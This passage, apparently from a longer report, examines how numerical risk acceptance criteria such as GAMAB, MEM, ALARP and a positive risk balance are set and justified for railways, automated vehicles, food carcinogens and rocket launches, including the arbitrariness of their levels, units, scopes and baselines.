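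The Commission forbids the use of these targets for a whole national railway. Jovicic (2017) writes in *Guide for the application of the CSM design targets (CSM-DT)*, prepared for the EU's railway agency, that an overall criterion covering everything that contributes to safety is "currently not possible" because railways are too complex and varied. The targets instead reflect the safety that European railways already achieve, which Jovicic compares to that of civil aviation. They are mainly meant to let one country accept a risk assessment done in another. STRMTG also doubts purely numerical proof for a complete transport system, though it thinks numbers can suit a single function. European railways therefore have failure rates for functions that were not derived by dividing up an agreed number of deaths.

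These rates would be hard to apply to a learned component because, as Jovicic explains, they cover random hardware failures. The regulation has a separate category, systematic failure, for failures that occur "repeatedly under some particular combination of inputs". If a detector always misses people crouching beside parked cars at dusk, that is a systematic failure. The Commission requires suitable safety and quality processes for systematic failures, much as aviation does for software.

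### When nothing comparable exists

GAMAB can't be applied directly to a system without a predecessor. One option is to compare the system's parts with existing ones. STRMTG notes that most new systems combine subsystems already in use elsewhere, and it accepts several reference systems for one project. But it adds that safe subsystems don't guarantee a safe whole, because each system connects them differently and operates in its own environment.

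When a function is entirely new, an explicit analysis must replace the comparison with an existing system. France now applies GAMAB to automated passenger transport by road, as set out in STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025). Where such a system has neither a suitable standard nor an acceptable reference system, STRMTG's *Technical Guide for “GAME” demonstration for ARTS* calls for a detailed risk analysis. Approval can then proceed, but somebody must set the safety objective without an existing record to copy. Van Veen warns that for a wholly new subject most of the data will be educated guesses, and that people can identify only the risks they can imagine. Using human drivers as the baseline, as a positive risk balance does, avoids part of this problem.

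MEM does better here because its limit exists before the technology does. But a limit doesn't help to estimate the risk, which is still an educated guess.

### When the old system was dangerous

GAMAB seems to allow a new railway that is as dangerous as the existing one, even if the existing one kills too many people. Van Veen observes that the EU method starts from the premise that the current situation is safe. AI developers who compare a new model with existing ones make a similar assumption.

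French and EU law both address this by updating the baseline. The French decree adjusts the existing level of safety for changes in good engineering practice and takes account of experience with comparable systems. Under the EU regulation, a reference system must have proved acceptably safe in use and must still qualify for approval today. A company therefore couldn't justify a new train by comparing it with a 50-year-old one that no regulator would now allow.

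This deals with the worst cases, but it weakens the original argument for GAMAB because the standard no longer comes only from a risk the public has lived with. Like ALARP, it also depends on what engineers and regulators currently consider good practice.

Updating the baseline also raises the standard over time. Haugen and Rausand read "at least" as a demand for continuous improvement. STRMTG reads equivalence as a ban on getting worse, which fits the wording better, since an exact copy of the old system would be "at least as good". If the baseline never changed, companies could keep building that copy forever.

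### When every system claims its own allowance

MEM allows each new system to add 1 in 100,000 to a person's annual risk of death. If ten systems each added that much, a person exposed to all of them would face an extra risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the most HSE would tolerate for someone living near a hazardous plant. Twenty systems would add 2 in 10,000, doubling the death rate on which the rule is based.

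One defence of the rule is that few people face the maximum risk from every system, and a new system often replaces an old one. A tramway that replaces a bus route removes the risk from the buses, so the net increase in risk is smaller than the allowance. Dividing by 20 also leaves some room for risks to accumulate. These arguments hold as long as the number of systems stays near 20 and everyone counts them in the same way. A car maker could count the brakes, the steering and the pedestrian detector as one system or as three, and counting them as three would triple the total allowance.

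GAMAB has a milder version of the problem, because a company can split a large change into many small ones that each seem harmless. EU law has two safeguards against this. When a company decides whether a change is significant enough for a full assessment, it must consider all recent safety-related changes that it had judged too small for one. It must also check that the risks it dismisses as broadly acceptable don't together exceed a defined share of the total. Both safeguards require someone to keep a running record, which a railway can do for its own network. MEM would need a record of every technology a person encounters, and the rule doesn't make anyone responsible for keeping it.

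## Safer than a human driver (positive risk balance)

A positive risk balance uses the safety record of human drivers as the baseline for automated cars. No earlier machine does what an automated car does, but people have driven cars for more than a century, and governments have counted the deaths and injuries.

Much of the idea's influence comes from the German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a panel of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and car-industry executives led by a former constitutional judge, Udo Di Fabio. Under the second of its 20 rules, licensing an automated system is "not justifiable unless" the system promises less harm than human driving, "in other words a positive balance of risks". Under the third, if the balance is positive, risks that technology cannot remove are no reason to keep such systems off the road.

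As with GAMAB, the argument starts from harm that people already put up with. Replacing human drivers with something less harmful leaves people better off, and refusing to do so means some people die in avoidable crashes. The Ethics Commission thought that introducing automated driving might be an ethical duty if it could prevent harm. But it did not support making people use it, because it did not think a general gain in safety was enough to justify that.

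The word "unless" makes a positive balance necessary for a licence, but other conditions can apply too. The Ethics Commission put the protection of individuals ahead of "all other utilitarian considerations". It also wanted manufacturers to prevent accidents wherever practically possible and to keep improving cars they had already sold. The word "promises" allows the balance to be a forecast. A regulator has to decide before the new cars have much of a record, so it compares a measured rate of harm for human drivers with a predicted rate for the cars.

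### From a comparison to a number

BMW had to turn the principle into a requirement for its Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks at something else. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe how. They sort injuries into three overlapping levels: light or worse, severe or worse, and fatal. At every level, the system must satisfy

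k × (injuries per hour with the system) < (injuries per hour with human drivers)

where k is a safety factor greater than 1.

Werling and colleagues illustrate this with accident statistics of 750 slight injuries, 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths per billion hours of human driving. Injuries that are severe or worse therefore occur 150 times per billion hours, or 1.5 times per 10 million hours. The rates for the other two levels are calculated the same way. These figures are only illustrative, and they warn that their examples give up some realism for clarity. The safety factor of 2 in the table's last column is also invented.

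| Injury level | Human drivers, per hour | Limit for the system, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Light or worse | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Severe or worse | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Fatal | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |

Separate limits stop a manufacturer from offsetting extra deaths with a large drop in bruises. The safety factor leaves a margin for error, but the principle of a positive balance doesn't determine its size. Any factor above 1 would satisfy the principle, and doubling the factor halves every limit that engineers then pass down to the sensors and software.

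The European Commission used a broader baseline for its indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. A manufacturer may use a different measure or method if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services in the same operating conditions. Guidance from the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) mentions injury rates, collision rates and the energy of impact as possible measures. The choice of measure can decide the outcome, because a car that crashes rarely but at full speed may compare well on collisions even if it compares badly on deaths.

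The JRC adds that manufacturers may take into account the public's low tolerance of crashes by automated vehicles, and that it may be good practice to raise the standard over time. Neither adjustment follows from the accident data.

### Which driver?

Accident statistics cover all drivers, including those who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Koopman and Widen (2024) note in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that a regulator could leave drunk drivers out of the baseline. Suppose that human drivers cause 100 deaths per billion hours of driving, and that drunk drivers account for 30 of those deaths but only 1% of the hours. Sober drivers then cause 70 deaths in 990 million hours, or about 71 per billion, so leaving out drunk drivers tightens the limit for automated vehicles by 29%.

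The argument for using the average driver as the benchmark assumes that the new cars will replace average drivers. If they do, beating the average is enough to reduce total deaths. But a driverless taxi that takes people home from a bar may replace some very bad driving, while one that replaces an experienced taxi driver might be safer than average and still cause more deaths than that driver would have. To predict how many lives would be saved, a regulator would have to know who would otherwise have been driving.

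The case for a stricter comparison, with a careful and competent driver, is that nobody defends drunk driving as an acceptable standard, so it seems odd to let a manufacturer benefit from its inclusion in the average. But police forces don't keep separate accident statistics for careful drivers. Under the EU rules, manufacturers are meant to take account of competent and careful driving "where available", along with the state of the art in technology. The figure of 10⁻⁷ reflects neither, as the JRC concedes, because it comes from aggregate accident data and so represents average driving.

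### The careful and competent driver in law

Regulators have nevertheless moved towards the stricter comparison. In June 2026 the UN forum that harmonises vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), an automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human. The rules fall under two separate treaties, as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Regulation No. 185 was still pending in early December. The Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July, and governments have six months from the UN's notice to object (United Nations, 2026), so the objection period runs to late January 2027 at the earliest.

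The UN rules don't contain a figure like 10⁻⁷. The law firm Sidley explains in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft relied on a safety case instead of a single performance measure. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to sell.

Draft guidance on the rules largely lets manufacturers choose the driver they compare the car with. As summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, "competent and careful" is a general concept, and manufacturers should explain how they define and apply it. They may use a reference driver, such as a model of a person with a given reaction time, work from a description of good driving behaviour, or combine approaches. The guidance doesn't presume that any one approach is better. The UN forum could adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal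 for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

This flexibility suits a technology that is still changing, but two manufacturers could meet the same legal standard with quite different drivers in mind.

The EU rules include standards for behaviour. In towns and on country roads, a fully automated vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at walking pace. If something hides the pedestrian until late, the vehicle must slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. A manufacturer must meet these requirements even if its vehicles have a low average death rate.

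The EU also limited approval of fully automated vehicles to small series of up to 1,500 registrations per type a year, according to Europalov, a Norwegian guide to EU law. If each of those vehicles ran for 4,000 hours in its first year, the indicative limit would allow 0.6 deaths in total. The cap therefore restricts both the harm a bad design can do and how much anyone can learn from the first year's deaths. Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 24 March 2026 removed the cap for automated valet parking, where the car parks itself.

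Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also uses the careful and competent human driver as its standard. The United States has no federal equivalent. Koopman and Widen explain that American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards and need no approval before selling them. The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, and the update may cover safety cases, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The public can comment until 31 July 2027.

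GlobalAutoRegs also records a Japanese proposal from October 2026 to consider whether end-to-end systems need separate requirements. In these systems, a single AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to deciding how to drive. Such a car can still be compared with human drivers, because the comparison requires only the number of crashes and the hours driven.

### Which roads and which cars?

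Driving is much more dangerous on some roads than on others. Koopman and Widen cite Pennsylvania, where the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on the safest, the state's toll motorway. An automated car that stayed on the motorway could look much safer than the average driver without driving any better than the human drivers around it.

The obvious remedy is to compare an automated system's crashes with human crashes on the same roads, at the same times and in the same weather. Werling and colleagues point out that restricting the system to easier conditions usually reduces its risk considerably, but may also tighten the limit on acceptable risk, because people crash less in those conditions too.

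Matching also leaves less data, because every extra condition reduces the number of deaths to count. The fairest baseline can therefore also be the least certain. The JRC warns that it is not simple to break down crash records by the conditions in which a particular vehicle will operate, and that different databases record severity differently. Koopman and Widen suggest that a safety margin of ten times or more would make the small differences unimportant, but they recognise that it might also be stricter than a positive balance requires.

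The age of the cars matters as well. Koopman and Widen imagine comparing a new automated car, with the latest safety equipment, on empty city streets in fair weather with the statistical average, a cheaper 12-year-old car that people sometimes drive in snow, at dusk or after a few drinks. If the new car has fewer crashes, the reason may be its automatic emergency brakes rather than its automated driving.

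They call this a risk subsidy. Suppose the existing fleet has 10 crashes in a given distance. New cars with automatic brakes have 6 when people drive them and 8 when a computer does. The computer crashes 20% less often than the fleet but 33% more often than people driving the same cars. Koopman and Widen cite an analysis by Noah Goodall that found a similar pattern with an early driver-supervised feature. Crashes were an estimated 11% more frequent with the feature on than off, although the cars still crashed much less often than the US fleet as a whole.

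The safety gained from new brakes can legitimately offset the risk added by automation if people would buy the brakes only as part of an automated car, because the car then does save lives. If they would have bought the brakes anyway, the automation causes additional deaths that the comparison with the fleet does not show.

### Which crashes count?

BMW's criterion covers what Werling and colleagues call self-inflicted crashes. It excludes collisions that other road users cause through misconduct and that the system cannot prevent. This is reasonable when someone rams the car from behind while it waits at a red light, since better software wouldn't have helped. But the number of crashes counted depends heavily on how a company decides which ones its system could not have prevented.

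Blame is a poor guide to whether a driverless car is safer than a human driver. Koopman and Widen describe a driverless taxi that turned left across the path of a speeding car. The taxi had predicted that the car would turn, because it was in a turn-only lane. When the car kept coming, the taxi stopped in front of it. The company attributed more of the fault to the other driver, but a cautious person would have waited for the car to pass.

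They also imagine a fleet of driverless taxis that brake unexpectedly, so that people run into the back of them twice as often as they run into human-driven cars. The law usually blames the driver behind. Here is an example with invented numbers of crashes over the same distance:

| | Human drivers | Automated cars |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes that the driver or system caused | 10 | 5 |
| Crashes that others caused | 10 | 20 |
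| Total | 20 | 25 |

Automation halves the number of crashes in the first row but increases the total by a quarter. A careless analyst could find an even larger reduction by comparing the 5 crashes that the automated cars caused with all 20 in the human record.

Koopman and Widen would require an automated car to do better than human drivers both on the crashes it causes and on total crashes. This is sounder than counting only the crashes it causes, because the total also reflects how well the car avoids crashes by driving defensively when other people make mistakes. Crashes that nobody could have avoided mostly cancel out, since they appear in the totals for both the car and human drivers.

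### Does a lower total excuse new victims?

A positive risk balance can hide a change in who gets hurt. Koopman and Widen quote Goodall's example of an automated vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants and 100 more pedestrians. It saves a net 900 lives, so it would pass a test based on total deaths. But the pedestrians, who didn't choose the technology and don't ride in it, are in more danger than before.

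The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving also considered how to program a car for an accident it can't avoid. It prohibited offsetting one victim against another. However, it thought that programming a car to injure as few people as possible could be justifiable if this reduced the risk to every road user equally. It compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand but is in everyone's interest at the time of the decision.

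That reasoning would rule out licensing Goodall's vehicle, because pedestrians could not have agreed to it in their own interest. In 2020, an expert group advising the European Commission similarly recommended that no category of road user should face a higher risk of harm. Engineers could follow this recommendation by applying BMW's inequality separately to pedestrians, cyclists and people in cars. They would then need more evidence, since there are fewer deaths in each group than in all three combined.

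A strict version of this rule could also block a large benefit because of a tiny increase in risk for one small group. Some tolerance for such increases seems unavoidable, but a regulator can't determine how much from the risk balance alone.

### Does it excuse negligence?

Another of Koopman and Widen's hypothetical fleets cuts pedestrian deaths by 90%, but every remaining death happens because a car rolls through a stop sign. They argue that the public would not accept this, and that courts shouldn't either. Legal fault depends on what a driver did in a particular crash, whatever that driver's record, so in their view saving 1,000 lives does not excuse one homicide.

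A death counts the same whether or not a traffic rule was involved, as a defender of the positive balance could point out. But a car that ignores stop signs has a fault that its maker can find and probably fix, so some of the remaining deaths could be prevented at little cost. Under the British duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable, the maker would have to fix the fault regardless of how many lives the car had already saved.

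The Ethics Commission took a similar view of liability. It wrote that when a faulty airbag kills someone, the death remains a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything anyone could reasonably expect to minimise the risk. The same test would distinguish a pedestrian detector's rare, unforeseeable miss from a decision to let cars roll through junctions.

### Is slightly safer safe enough?

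Koopman and Widen conclude that a positive risk balance is necessary but not sufficient. They would add limits on shifting risk to vulnerable groups, a ban on negligent driving, compliance with industry safety standards, and attention to ethics and fairness. They also worry that the industry will lose the public's trust by promising fewer deaths when it can't yet prove that claim.

The best-known reply comes from Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, who argued in 2017 against waiting for automated cars to be nearly perfect. Koopman and Widen credit them with popularising the idea that cars 10% safer than human drivers should go on the road. Suppose that human drivers kill 1,000 people a year in some country, and that automated cars could replace them all today and kill 900 a year. If the government instead waits ten years for cars that would kill only 100 a year, an extra 1,000 people die during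 the wait.

The calculation changes if early crashes turn people against the technology. Suppose the country adopts the first cars, abandons them after ten years of bad publicity, and goes back to human drivers for two years before it accepts the better ones. That two-year delay causes 1,800 additional deaths, more than the early cars prevented. The dispute therefore depends partly on how the public would react, and neither side has much evidence about that.

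The reply is strongest against demands for near perfection. It is a weaker answer to Koopman and Widen's other conditions, because a manufacturer can usually make a car obey stop signs without delaying it for ten years. Deploying early cars would also raise a question of fairness if they were more dangerous than human drivers. Some advocates would accept extra deaths now so that the technology matures sooner, but the people who die now are not the ones who benefit later. The Ethics Commission's rule excludes this trade-off, unless the rule allows the promised reduction in harm to come later.

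Survey evidence suggests that the public wants much more than a 10% improvement. Koopman and Widen report that Liu and colleagues (2018) found people might tolerate automated cars four to five times as safe as human drivers, but the cars would have to be a hundred times as safe for the risk to be broadly acceptable. If average human driving causes 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, the limits would be about 2 × 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour.

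Survey answers like these are a weak basis for an exact limit. Few people have a clear idea of how dangerous driving is now, and someone who asks for a hundredfold improvement may still get into a driverless taxi that offers less. But the answers do suggest that a positive risk balance alone may not win public acceptance, which is a reason to choose a safety factor well above 1.

### What driverless fleets have shown

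When Koopman and Widen wrote, driverless taxi companies claimed perhaps one to three million miles each. Much better evidence came in 2025, when the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* published a study by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. The study compared Waymo's crash rates over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to the end of January 2025, with human crash rates for the same types of vehicle and road in the same places.

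Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers, with a 95% confidence interval from 87% to 99%. Intersection crashes that set off an airbag were 91% less frequent, with an interval from 76% to 98%. Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also less frequent, by statistically significant amounts. None of the 11 crash types was significantly more frequent.

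These results answer several of the objections above, at least for injuries. The human baseline is matched to the roads Waymo's cars use, and the breakdown by crash type shows no sign that the cars moved risk from their passengers onto pedestrians. Reductions of over 90% are hard to explain by newer brakes alone. Waymo's researchers did the analysis and the company supplied the mileage, but the crash data came from reports that US law requires companies to file. The findings apply only to Waymo's cars in the places where they operate, and another company's software could do much worse.

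The evidence on deaths is far weaker. Koopman and Widen put the American average at about one death per 74 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to cause about 0.77 deaths in 56.7 million miles and would have a 46% chance of causing none. Even a record of no deaths over this distance could not have shown that the cars were less deadly than human drivers. Showing that directly takes hundreds of millions of miles.

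Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a company can try to use the number of injuries to predict the number of deaths. In BMW's illustrative figures, human drivers cause 900 injuries in a billion hours, and 1 in 90 of those injuries is fatal. If an automated car reduced the injuries to 180 and the same share were fatal, deaths would fall from 10 to 2. But the share might change. A car that avoids most minor collisions but occasionally fails to see an obstacle at full speed could cause 180 injuries, of which 1 in 18 is fatal, and still cause 10 deaths.

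Past mileage is also an uncertain guide to future safety because every car in a fleet runs the same software. Many cars can therefore fail in the same way at once, which human drivers rarely do. Koopman and Widen warn that a defective update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company withdrew it, and that a power cut affecting traffic signals could disrupt hundreds of cars at once.

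## The objection that the numbers are arbitrary

Every criterion described so far contains at least one number that nobody derived, such as HSE's factor of ten between workers and the public, MEM's division by 20 or BMW's safety factor. Sceptics object that engineers then treat the result as a fact and divide it among components, so that a pedestrian detector passes or fails by a figure that could easily have been ten times higher or lower.

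The objection covers four choices. The level is the size of the limit, such as 1 in a million. The unit is what the limit applies to, such as an hour, a lifetime, one car or a whole fleet. The scope is the set of hazards that count towards the limit. The baseline is the existing risk that makes the level seem acceptable, such as the risk from human drivers. A regulator can have good reasons for some of these choices but not others.

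### Where one in a million came from

Kelly (1991), in *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk*, describes one in a million as a common standard for the cancer risk left after a hazardous waste clean-up, and says that this standard has a major effect on costs. The figure was first used as a legal limit in American rules on food.

In 1958 Congress banned food additives that cause cancer in people or animals. It later allowed carcinogenic drugs for farm animals if they left "no residue" in food, which in practice meant no residue a laboratory could detect. In *When Risk Assessment Came to Washington*, Rodricks recalls from his time at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a strong carcinogen could be legal at a higher concentration than a weak one because it was harder to detect.

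The FDA wanted a limit based on risk instead, and found one in a 1961 paper by Nathan Mantel and William Bryan. They called a dose "virtually safe" if it added no more than 1 in 100 million to the lifetime risk of cancer. Animal experiments typically detect only risks of about 1 in 10 or more, so scientists have to extrapolate to risks this small. If they assume that risk falls in proportion to dose, they divide the dose that gives tumours to 1 animal in 10 by 100,000 to reach a risk of 1 in a million, or by 10 million to reach 1 in 100 million. Other formulas fitted the experiments equally well but gave very different risks at low doses, so the limit depended on the choice of formula as well as the chosen level of risk.

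*The DES "Sensitivity of the Method" rulemakings, 1973 → 1977 → 1979* quotes the FDA's notices. In 1973 the FDA proposed a risk level of 1 in 100 million, which it called "arbitrary but conservative". Many commenters said this was too strict, and in 1977 the FDA raised the level to 1 in a million. In 1979 it explained that the level should be as high as possible without significantly increasing the risk of cancer, so that farmers could use the drugs. Outside suggestions had ranged from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100 million. The FDA found it "difficult to choose" between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and chose the stricter figure.

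If all of the roughly 220 million Americans of the time had faced the maximum risk from one drug, a level of 1 in a million would have allowed 220 extra cancers over their lifetimes, and 1 in 10,000 would have allowed 22,000. Rodricks calls the choice of level a policy decision rather than a scientific one. The chosen level is still law, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Regulation of Carcinogenic Compounds Used in Food-Producing Animals* (1987).

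Other limits on carcinogens are far looser. In a 1988 study cited by the National Academies' *Review of Acceptable Cancer Risk Levels*, 70% of the carcinogens examined still carried a lifetime risk above 1 in a million after regulation, and 30% carried a risk above 1 in 10,000. The FDA itself accepted a risk of 1 in 10,000 from PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, in fish. The American workplace limit for acrylonitrile, which is used to make plastics, left a risk of 39 in 1,000, or 39,000 times the FDA's level for animal drugs. The World Health Organization used 1 in 100,000 for drinking water and did not say how it chose that level.

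### Three hazards or one total

Rocket launches show how much the scope of a limit can matter. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limits the expected number of public casualties from each commercial launch it licenses. It used to set three limits of 30 in a million, one each for debris, toxic gases and the blast wave from an explosion. The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million covering all three hazards.

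The new limit looks more than three times as lax, but the old ones together allowed 90 in a million, so the permitted total rose by only 11%. The bigger change is in which launches pass. These three are invented, with expected casualties per million launches:

| Launch | Debris | Toxic gases | Blast | Total | Old limits | New limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 29 | 29 | 29 | 87 | Pass | Pass |
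| B | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | Fail | Pass |
| C | 60 | 50 | 30 | 140 | Fail | Pass |

Under the old limits, launch B failed although it was less than half as dangerous as launch A. A single limit on total risk is easier to defend, because a casualty is equally bad whichever of the three hazards causes it.

Launch C passes because the FAA rounds estimates to one significant figure, so anything up to 149 in a million counts as 1 in 10,000. ACTA, a company that analyses launch risks, objected that this effectively raised the limit by half. The FAA replied that the estimates are too uncertain for the difference to mean anything. The Delta II rocket, for example, had failed 9 times in 227 launches, and valid methods gave estimates from under 2% to over 4% for its chance of failing on one later flight. This uncertainty is a good reason to avoid false precision, but it doesn't justify rounding in the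 launch company's favour. ACTA had suggested a limit of 9 in 100,000, which would have been stricter under the same rounding, but the FAA rejected it.

The FAA took the level from the US Air Force, which had raised its own limit in 2010 after more than 5,000 launches. A good safety record over that many launches is weak evidence for either figure. Even at a risk of 100 expected casualties per million launches, the expected total over 5,000 launches would have been only 0.5, with at least a 60% chance that nobody was hurt. The FAA denied relying on past success, and cited the judgement of the Air Force and NASA and a law that lets it regulate only as far as safety requires.

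The FAA can license only deliberate re-entries, so its risk limit does not count the risk from a spacecraft that breaks down in orbit and later falls to Earth uncontrolled. The FAA also sets separate limits for launch and re-entry, which add up to 2 in 10,000 for an orbital mission that includes both. The current Code of Federal Regulations still sets the launch limit at 1 in 10,000.

### An hour of driving and a fleet of millions

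The choice of unit can make the same risk look negligible or serious. The FDA's one in a million is a risk of cancer over a lifetime, while HSE's is a risk of death in a year. Over 70 years, HSE's figure adds up to about 1 in 14,000.

For cars, the unit is usually an hour. At one death per billion hours, someone who drives 300 hours a year has a yearly risk of about 1 in 3.3 million. But if ten million cars with the same system each run 300 hours a year, the fleet drives three billion hours and the system kills three people a year.

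Fraunhofer's *What is an acceptable risk* previews a proposal for Safetronic 2025, an automotive safety event, that starts from this problem. According to the preview, ALARP, GAMAB, MEM and positive risk balance are all inconsistent with the incident record of mature, safety-critical car systems. Its example is a driver-assistance system installed in more than 100,000 vehicles and used for more than 1,000 hours over each vehicle's life. At those minimums, a system that causes one death per billion hours has about a 10% chance of killing at least one person.

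The proposal is to aim for "effectively no fleet incidents" (ENFLI), which means making a critical event so unlikely that nobody would expect one anywhere in the fleet during the product's lifetime. Suppose, for illustration, that this means at most a 1% chance. If 100,000 vehicles each use the system for 1,000 hours, the rate can be at most 10⁻¹⁰ critical events per hour of use. For ten million vehicles, the limit would be 10⁻¹².

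ENFLI counts violations of safety goals, such as a rule that the car must not brake hard for no reason, rather than deaths. Engineers weight each violation by how critical it is. The simplest method uses the four levels of ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for faults in electronic systems. A violation at the highest level has a weight of 1, and each level below has a tenth of the weight of the one above. Engineers can refine the weights by expert judgement, though Fraunhofer accepts that the method might be unusable where no reasonable judgement is possible.

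This brings the limit closer to what a manufacturer and the public will see, but it still requires arbitrary choices. Somebody has to decide how unlikely an event must be to count as "not expected" and whether two models with the same software form one fleet or two.

The choice of baseline also affects whether a system passes. Mature car parts are a sensible baseline for an assistance system that could brake or steer wrongly while a person drives, but a poor one for a system that replaces the driver. In BMW's illustrative figures, human drivers cause ten deaths per billion hours, or 30 a year over the three billion hours in the example above. An automated system that caused three deaths a year would save 27 lives a year and still fail ENFLI.

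### Watching people or asking them

If people's behaviour showed how much risk they accept, regulators could measure the right level instead of choosing it. Chauncey Starr tried to do this in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). He argued that society has found acceptable balances between benefit and harm by trial and error, so past accident records should reveal them.

Otway and Cohen (1975) summarise the results in *Revealed Preferences*. People seemed willing to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. The acceptable risk also seemed to rise with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people might accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. Starr suggested that people judge other risks against the risk of death from disease.

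Otway and Cohen then tried to reproduce the cube rule from Starr's own data. For voluntary activities, the best fit was a power of 1.8, so doubling the benefit multiplies the acceptable risk by about 3.5. For involuntary activities, Starr had only four data points, and one of them, natural hazards, had no measured benefit. Without that point, the best fit was roughly a sixth power, so doubling the benefit multiplies the acceptable risk by about 64. The fitted lines for voluntary and involuntary risks also crossed, so no single ratio such as 1,000 could describe the gap.

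The inputs were uncertain too. Starr put the yearly benefit of electricity at about $1,000 per person, but Otway and Cohen used a different method and got about $100. Under the cube rule, that tenfold difference alone changes the acceptable risk by a factor of 1,000. Otway and Cohen did not say which figure was right, and they noted that Starr had carefully qualified his results. They objected that others were treating those results almost as laws of behaviour.

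Another weakness of past behaviour as evidence of consent is that people may have taken a risk because they didn't know about it or had no affordable alternative. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues therefore asked people directly, surveying members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands. *What makes risk acceptable* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) reports a 2013 repeat of the study with 83 Americans recruited online.

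The participants considered 30 activities and technologies. One group first rated their risks and the other their benefits. Everyone then judged whether each was too risky, acceptable, or safer than it needed to be, and by what factor. These are some of the averages, where 2 means that the activity should be twice as safe and 0.5 means that it could be twice as risky:

| Activity | Rated risks first | Rated benefits first |
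|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicles | 7.9 | 4.7 |
| Nuclear power | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Smoking | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Commercial aviation | 0.7 | 0.8 |

These answers are a problem for Starr's assumption, because people who live with the risk of car crashes every day still want driving to be several times safer. But the two groups differed considerably on cars, perhaps because one had just been thinking about benefits. With so few participants, some of the difference may be due to chance.

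Surveys are better at showing which features of a risk matter to people. In both studies, two factors explained much of how people saw risks: dread, which was strongest for catastrophic or fatal hazards, and how new or poorly understood the hazard seemed. Dread had more influence in 2013 than in 1978, and was more closely linked to whether people took the risk voluntarily and could control it. This supports a stricter limit for a hazard that can kill many people who never chose it, but doesn't establish how much stricter the limit should be.

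### Letting a number decide

The Norwegian risk researchers Terje Aven and Eirik Abrahamsen object even to carefully chosen fixed criteria, partly because a limit set in advance draws attention away from comparing the alternatives. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year, and a company can build one plant with a risk of 0.9 in 10,000 or, for slightly more money, another with a risk of 0.1 in 10,000. Both pass, so the company has little reason to consider the safer one. Aven also stresses that a risk estimate depends on the knowledge behind it. A simple limit doesn't distinguish an estimate of 1 in 100,000 based on decades of records from the same estimate based on a chain of guesses.

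The requirement to make risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) resolves the complaint about alternatives, because risk must be reduced further where reasonably practicable even after the limit is met. The complaint about knowledge remains, and it is most serious for new technology.

Abrahamsen and Aven also argue that authorities should set the criteria, because a company doesn't bear all the harm it causes. Suppose an accident would cost a company £50 million and its neighbours another £150 million, and a precaution costing £1 million a year would cut the yearly chance of the accident by one percentage point. On average, the precaution would save the company £500,000 a year, half of what it costs, but would save society as a whole £2 million a year, twice what it costs. A company that sets its own risk limit will therefore tend to set it too high, even if it calculates honestly. Making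 the company compensate its neighbours would narrow the gap between its losses and society's, but it couldn't pay in full for a disaster that bankrupted it.

Another option is to use a legal standard instead of a number. In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) examined drafts of the EU's AI law. The European Commission wanted providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks "as far as possible", with no mention of cost. Fraser and Bello y Villarino call this unworkable. A provider can nearly always do more, so it has to stop somewhere, and the wording encourages it to stop where it is convenient without giving a principled reason.

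Fraser and Bello y Villarino prefer the European Parliament's amendments, which would require what is reasonable. Courts already apply this idea in negligence cases by weighing risk against burden, much as ALARP does. Fraser and Bello y Villarino add that such judgements depend on values, so they want detailed guidance from regulators and a real say for the people affected.

A reasonableness standard suits harms such as unfair treatment by a system that screens job applicants, which has no obvious equivalent of deaths per hour. It also makes the provider explain its reasons. But reasonableness can be arbitrary too, since two courts may weigh the same facts differently, and a company may learn whether it met the standard only after somebody has been hurt. Engineers also can't divide "reasonable" among the parts of a system, so they would still need a number, and without an official one they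 would choose it themselves.

### Why a convention can be justified

Defenders of numerical risk limits can argue that these limits, like speed limits, are useful even though their exact values are conventions. Nobody can prove that a speed limit of 50 km/h is right and 49 wrong, but the limit is useful because it applies to every driver, drivers know it in advance, and a public authority has the power to set and change it.

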